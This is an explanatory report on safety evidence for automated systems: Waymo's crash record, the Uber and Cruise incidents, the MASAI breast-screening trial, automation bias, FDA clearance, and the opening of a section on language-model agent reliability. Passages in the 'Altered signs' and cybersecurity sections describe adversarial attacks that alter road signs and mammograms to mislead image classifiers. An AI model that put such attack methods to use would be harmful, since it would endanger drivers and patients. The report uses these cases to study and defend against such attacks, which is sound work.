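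Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Once the cars enter commercial service, however, the public in effect takes part in the test, and the miles accumulate much faster than they would with Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet. Waymo has about 3,000 cars and drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026.

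### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they include only the random variation in Waymo's crashes.

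| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's cars were also in fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (seven, compared with 93 expected for human drivers) and cyclists (nine, compared with 65). The number of crashes fell most at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end collisions had the smallest percentage reduction, 48%, with 88 compared with an expected 169. They now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was the one in front.

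Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, and the company has an interest in the result. They published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and took the crashes from reports that NHTSA requires, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, though the mileage comes from Waymo. A separate analysis, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. It compares only the mix of crash types, so it can't show whether driverless cars crash less. Its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fall the most.

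### Choosing the baseline

The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, yet each driver has crashed after 100. A fleet's crash rate has to be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles.

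Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, which is good evidence that the correction doesn't create the result.

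The human crash rates also vary widely between cities. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The weighting by district may make San Francisco's drivers look more dangerous than they are, but Waymo's overall rate would still be 66% lower than the human benchmark if Phoenix's figure were used for every city.

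Waymo's driverless cars have fewer insurance claims than human-driven cars, and little of the difference is because they are newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

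Nobody has compared driverless cars with careful, sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles those drivers travel. As a rough check, if impaired drivers are involved in 30% of serious crashes, as they are in 30% of deaths, removing those crashes from the human benchmark would leave about 41, still far more than the driverless cars' three.

The results apply only to the kind of driving Waymo does. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that its cars are restricted to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison get almost no snow, and the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day. The data are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on these streets, but they can't show how safe another company's cars are or how Waymo's would perform in a snowy winter.

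### Whether the miles support a claim about deaths

Waymo's total is now within 4 million miles of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required. But Waymo says it has not driven enough to make a statistical claim about deaths, and it publishes no separate comparison for them.

At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 3.2 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death belongs in the comparison because the human statistics also include blameless drivers. With even one death counted, Waymo's record is not statistically significant, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 17% chance of doing at least as well. With no deaths, that chance would be 4%, just low enough to be significant.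 The national rate is a poor benchmark for city streets, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Fatal crashes are mostly more violent versions of serious-injury crashes, so a fleet with far fewer serious crashes probably kills fewer people. A rare fault that killed several people at once would be an exception, and 271 million miles without such a crash could not rule one out.

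### Tempe, 2018

The failures show how such faults arise. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, reconstructed what the system did:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
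|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; the software recognises the danger but delays braking for one second |
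| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg more than four seconds before the car had to brake hard to stop in time. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and they relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime.

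The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. This was the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had recently gone from two people in each test car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided the collision in 17.

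### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. The car then tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

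Most human drivers would have known they had just run someone over and would have stayed where they were. An average crash rate reveals little about the risk of this kind of mistake, because moving the car is the right response to nearly every other collision.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not made the dragging clear to regulators. Cruise recalled 950 cars and later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The comparison between driverless cars and human drivers relies on the same kind of company reports, so its value depends on whether regulators punish false ones.

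### School buses and shared software

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company as attributing the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature could register a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then set off again. The recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles with software released from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

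A fleet whose cars all run the same version of the software risks correlated failure. If each of 3,000 human drivers has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, independently of the others, about 30 will make it, and the number will rarely be below 15 or above 45. If 3,000 cars share a program, and on 1% of days some condition makes it fail everywhere, the average is still 30 failures a day, but all 3,000 cars fail at once on those days and none fail on other days. Emergency services can cope with about 30 failures every day much more easily than with 3,000 at once.

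Driverless cars can also depend on the same remote staff. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation faster than remote staff could answer them. Cars stood still at intersections across the city.

One software correction can reach every car that shares the software within days, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving, but this is an advantage only if the correction works. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, continued to record school bus violations after Waymo finished its update in November, for a total of 23 by late January. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates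 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary finding that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that people illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times in a school year, but nobody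 has published the rate per encounter needed to compare human drivers fairly with driverless cars.

Eleven days later, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said on its website that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The model may well be right about reaction times, but it assumes that the human would have been driving just as fast. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school with children arriving. Blad notes that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

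Frequent software changes also weaken the statistical evidence. Waymo pools its miles across all versions, but a new release can introduce a fault that earlier ones did not have, as the 20 August release did. At the current pace, a single version would need about 16 months in service to accumulate 275 million miles.

### Four standards and one pedestrian

Car manufacturers use several safety standards, each covering a different way a car can become dangerous. For example, a driverless car might be required to detect a pedestrian moving into its path in time to stop, on lit city streets at up to 30 miles an hour. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 13 metres to brake. If the computer takes half a second to react, the car travels another 7 metres, so it has to recognise the pedestrian at least 20 metres away.

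ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. Failing to brake for a pedestrian could kill, pedestrians are common in cities, and a driverless car has no driver to step in. The hazard therefore gets the highest grade, ASIL D, for which the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Engineers then look for causes such as a loose camera cable or a corrupted memory cell, and might add a second sensor or a pair of processors that check each other.

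A car can meet all these requirements and still hit the pedestrian because its network fails to recognise her. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functions that work as designed but are unsafe. Engineers who apply the standard search for "triggering conditions", such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit stretch of road. In the Tempe case, they might have changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, or restricted the operational design domain until the problem was solved. For conditions they have not thought of, they rely on large amounts of varied driving and simulation, and must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

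ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components. For the pedestrian requirement, developers would check how many training images show people with bicycles, wheelchairs or pushchairs in poor light, and whether annotators labelled a person with a bicycle as one object or two. They would also set a limit on missed detections. If the limit is one pedestrian in 10,000, they need 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement among its members than a full standard requires.

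UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its operation, including remote assistants and software updates. The developer has to connect the evidence from the other three standards to the claim that the car is acceptably safe, though UL 4600 does not set how safe a car must be. An independent assessor then looks for gaps. The developer must also monitor whether the assumptions hold in service. If the developer assumed one missed pedestrian in 10,000 and finds five in the cars' records, the argument has failed, even if nobody was hurt.

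The main problem in the Tempe, San Francisco and school bus cases was that the design worked as intended in a situation its designers had misjudged. All three cases therefore fall within the scope of ISO 21448. Methods are weakest in this area because no amount of testing can show that engineers have thought of every triggering condition.

### Altered signs

None of these failures involved an attacker, but deliberate changes to a road sign can also make an image classifier fail. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues altered a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames. The classifier was a research network that sorted cropped images of signs, so the result does not show that a real car would have failed to stop.

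*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular model's sign recognition, but most were much less successful than the earlier literature suggested. One reason is that some systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attack that hides the sign for only part of the car's approach has no effect. A driverless taxi can also compare what it sees with a stored map and with other sensors, which makes an altered stop sign less dangerous. The map does not help with obstacles or temporary signs, because it does not include them.

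### Driverless-vehicle law

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, none of which measures how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can demand crash reports, investigate and press for a recall, so it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. The states decide who may operate driverless cars. California requires permits, and since July 2026 its police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

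Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations approve a model before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorways, and Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft relies on audits, tests, monitoring in service and a safety case from the manufacturer.

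China also approves vehicles in advance. In December 2025, the government approved the first two models under a national pilot programme for cars that can drive themselves on specified roads, but a driver must take over when asked. Cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan allow driverless taxis under their own rules. After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the industry ministry tightened its control of software updates to reduce the risk that one faulty version reaches a whole fleet.

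Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, because that average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Someone will have to work out how often careful and competent drivers crash before a company can show that its cars meet the standard. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services earlier.

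## AI in place of a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening researchers can decide at random which women's X-rays go through a system with AI. This allows a cleaner comparison than Waymo can make, because Waymo has to compare its cars with people who drove at other times and in other vehicles. The Swedish MASAI trial randomized about 106,000 women. Its final result, published in January 2026, is probably the strongest evidence so far on what happens when an AI component takes over part of a safety-critical job.

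### Double reading and missed cancers

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. In most European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, they discuss the case or pass it to a panel. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading and suggest that each reader examine between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. American clinics mostly use one reader. Fewer than one screened woman in 100 has a cancer that the readers can find, so readers are mostly watching for rare events, which people do badly.

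A second reader helps screening find somewhat more cancers. In a Spanish programme of 28,636 women, described in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, two readers found 148 cancers, while a single reader would have found 137. The second reader raised sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening catches, from 87.8% to 94.8%. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an older comparison, reported a rise in sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%.

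Even two readers leave many cancers undetected. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 Dutch women who were followed for two years. Screening found 704 cancers and another 162 were diagnosed afterwards, for a sensitivity of 81%. In Germany, sensitivity was about 70% between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

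The 162 are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Readers could not have caught many of them, because the tumour was invisible or did not yet exist. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* notes that reviewers who know a cancer followed can see it on the earlier mammogram in 20–25% of cases. A Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 37 of 119 as potentially missed. If a quarter of the Dutch interval cancers were visible, the readers overlooked about 40, or one for every 2,500 women screened. That is still nearly 5% of all the cancers, much worse than the error rates handbooks give for routine tasks. This estimate may overstate the readers' errors, because hindsight makes a faint shadow look more obvious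 than it was.

The human baseline also depends on how long researchers follow the women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months of a British screening, including those found at the next routine visit. By that measure, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. An AI with a reported sensitivity of 90% may be only as good as a radiologist with a reported sensitivity of 44% if the AI's figure comes from a shorter follow-up.

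### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned women in the Swedish screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI system, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

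*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's earlier analyses, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final one. The trial's two groups were almost equal in size.

| Outcome | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
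| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers did not recall) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, while the false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups. The number of readings fell by 44%, to little more than one per woman.

The trial's primary outcome was the interval-cancer rate, which matters more than the detection rate because screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early. A higher detection rate doesn't prove that it does. If an AI system led radiologists to find 100 more tumours that would never have caused harm but to miss 20 aggressive ones, the detection rate would rise, but so would the number of women who found a lump between screenings. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at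 screening.

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, the largest increase in interval cancers they agreed in advance to accept in return for a benefit such as saving radiologists' time. A 20% increase over the control group would mean a rate of 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women. To pass, the trial had to rule out an increase that large with 95% confidence. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so reading with AI narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, so it doesn't show that AI reduces them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites the 12% difference in AI's favour but notes that it was not significant.

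The detailed findings are consistent with the main result. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 versus 48). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

### Overdiagnosis

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. For some, the AI may only have brought forward a diagnosis that radiologists would have made at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how much overdiagnosis occurred either, because it counts every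 cancer found at screening as a success, including harmless ones.

Commentators on the first results, quoted in medwireNews (2023), were concerned about in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In the full trial, radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without. The European panel takes the opposite view, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more dangerous on average, so this favours the AI, but a slow-growing cancer can also be small and invasive. The next screening round would be more informative, because if the AI only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should then find correspondingly fewer cancers among the same women.

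### Other countries, other machines

MASAI tested one AI system in one national programme. British results with a different system, made by Google, suggest how much performance can change elsewhere. In stored mammograms from 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues found that the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, ten percentage points higher than the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity. They then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect any woman's care. At the two screening services that run these sites, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

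The researchers had set the system's threshold on images from 2016, and by 2023 the images or the women had changed. Despite this distribution shift, the system still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Recall rates can be measured quickly, but a shift in the other direction, towards missed cancers, would be much harder to notice because the interval cancers would appear over the following years.

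Newer X-ray equipment can have the same effect. On stored images, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened on one newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% of those screened on an older Hologic machine.

The equipment around the AI can fail too. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 29.1% of the women's images never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity. The AI itself rejected another 10.4% of examinations. These women still had two human readers, so the failures did no harm. A programme that had cut its staff to match the AI's expected workload would have had trouble finding those readers.

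Guideline writers have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggest using AI to support two readers, and suggest against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. Both recommendations rest on evidence of "very low certainty", and neither directly addresses MASAI's approach, in which some mammograms get one reader and others get two. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*, new Italian guidelines let programmes use AI to select which mammograms get a second reader, partly because there are too few radiologists.

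### When readers follow wrong advice

If the AI gives a cancer a low score, no second reader checks the mammogram, and the remaining reader sees the low score. A single error therefore weakens both safeguards. How much this matters depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category of suspicion after seeing a category they were told came from an AI system. The suggested category was right in all of the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong in 12 of the next 40.

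| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, but the danger in practice is smaller than the experiment suggests. The researchers made up the suggestions, 30% of those in the main set were wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Choosing the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman.

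In MASAI's arrangement, cancers that the AI overlooks are the greater concern. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced British readers examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze less often on these images. If two readers without AI each found 71% of such cancers independently, together they would find about 92%, so going from that to a single reader with AI would be a large loss. (The true figure is probably lower, because the two readers' misses are unlikely to be independent.)

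In the 14 cases where the AI marked a harmless area, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they did not simply follow its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one image on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive without AI, but only two did with it. Experience seems to protect readers more against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63.3% to 23.3%, but very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

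Readers can also trust an AI system too little. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's system in about 45,600 past screenings and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the disputed cases. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed an interval cancer, about twice as many as two human readers had. After arbitration, only 8.8% of these women would have been recalled, compared with 5.9% under ordinary double reading. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI.

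There was often good reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers could check the location, it had marked the wrong place. Using AI as the second reader still matched two human readers on sensitivity and specificity. It halved the number of initial readings but required 53% more arbitrations, which take longer than initial readings, so the estimated saving in reading time was 40%.

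MASAI measured how radiologists and AI performed together, so its result includes any automation bias its readers had, which is an advantage over laboratory experiments. But the trial can't show what happens after years of use. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so other changes might explain the drop. If radiologists lose skill in a similar way, the single reader in a MASAI-style programme would become a weaker check than the trial's readers were.

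### The Epic sepsis model

The MASAI researchers tested their system in a screening programme before recommending its use. By contrast, hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before any independent evaluation of it had appeared. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the result in 2021. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sánchez notes that doctors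 see alerts for one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how well a model works across a hospital.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to retrain it on their own patients' records before using it. A second Michigan study, published in 2024, examined how much of the original model's accuracy came from doctors' suspicions, which leave traces in the record when they order tests or drugs. A model that depends on those traces is not an independent check on doctors. When the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model ranked patients with sepsis higher than patients without it just 53% of the time.

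The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed Epic's model before hospitals adopted it. American law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided they can check the basis of its advice themselves. In 2022 the FDA said that software that warns of sepsis is normally a medical device. It authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024.

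### How the FDA clears AI devices

More than 95% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised went through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it less safe or effective. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure and then serve as a predicate for others. Only the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

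For software that reads images, the evidence is usually a test on stored images, which radiologists often read both with and without the software. In a published study of an early version of Transpara, 14 radiologists read 240 examinations. Such a study can show that readers do better with the system, but it's far too small to reveal a change in interval cancers, and its readers know they are taking part in a test. Clearing each device by comparison with a predicate can also lower standards over time. If five successive devices were each one percentage point less sensitive than their predicates, sensitivity would fall by five points in total, and a small study could easily miss each drop.

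An update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022 manufacturers have been able to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its system on images from new X-ray machines, test it on a fixed set of mammograms, and release the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay above stated limits. It could then make that change without a new submission, but it couldn't use the plan to change the device's intended use, for instance by removing the radiologist.

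It is hard to decide in advance which tests are sufficient for an update. *Performance across different versions* compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). Under MASAI's rule, this update would send more cancers to two readers, but nobody has measured its effect on interval cancers in a trial, and a new trial the size of MASAI would take years.

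### Recalls, monitoring and cybersecurity

The FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,300 entries by the end of 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list had been growing by more than 200 a year, so the total is probably now around 1,500.

Of 950 of these devices, 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total, according to a 2025 study of FDA recall records in *JAMA Health Forum*. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall often means only a software correction. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, but companies that test their products poorly may differ in other ways, so the link doesn't prove that more validation would have prevented the recalls.

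A low number of device recalls is also weak evidence of safety. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but someone first has to connect the harm with the device. If a system gives a cancer a low score and the woman finds a lump 18 months later, her doctor may never learn what the score was. Only a programme that links AI scores to cancer registries can detect a rise in such cases. The FDA does not generally require such links for cleared devices, though in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

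Cybersecurity requirements are stricter. Since 2023, manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, show that their processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list each device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these. Hospitals can use the component list to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw in a common software library affects their scanners.

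These measures deal mainly with conventional attacks, such as ransomware that shuts down a hospital's network. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asked manufacturers to consider threats specific to AI, including tampered training data and adversarial inputs. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh had shown in 2021 that adversarial inputs can mislead a model that reads mammograms. They altered images so that cancers looked benign or healthy tissue looked cancerous, and their diagnostic model changed its answer on 69% of the images it had first classified correctly. Five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images as fakes.

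An attacker has to get into a hospital's systems to alter a mammogram, so ordinary network security offers more protection here than it does against altered road signs. If an attacker does get in, the radiologist is a limited safeguard, because the radiologist would be given the same altered image as the AI.

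## Language-model agents measured against safety engineering

The FDA clears a mammography system for one stated use, so researchers know which errors to count. Developers train a large language model to continue text, and customers then use the same model for many tasks, such as writing software, answering complaints or searching files. Many customers now run the model as an agent, using a program called a scaffold. The scaffold carries out actions the model chooses, such as searching the web or changing a database, and returns the results to the model, repeating this until the task ends. Anyone building such an agent into a safety-critical system has to show how often it fails.

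Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can yet calculate this probability for an agent. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result in a forbidden way. Nobody can list the demands on an agent in advance, since it may encounter any web page or instruction. The operating conditions also change with the software around the agent.

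### Twelve measures of reliability

The researchers, who work at Princeton University, measured observable behaviour instead. They took four dimensions from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and split them into twelve measures:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost |
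| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change and when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and how severe the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every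 task five times.

For outcome consistency, they take the share of runs on a task that succeed, $\hat{p}$, and compute

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores $(1.6 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability.

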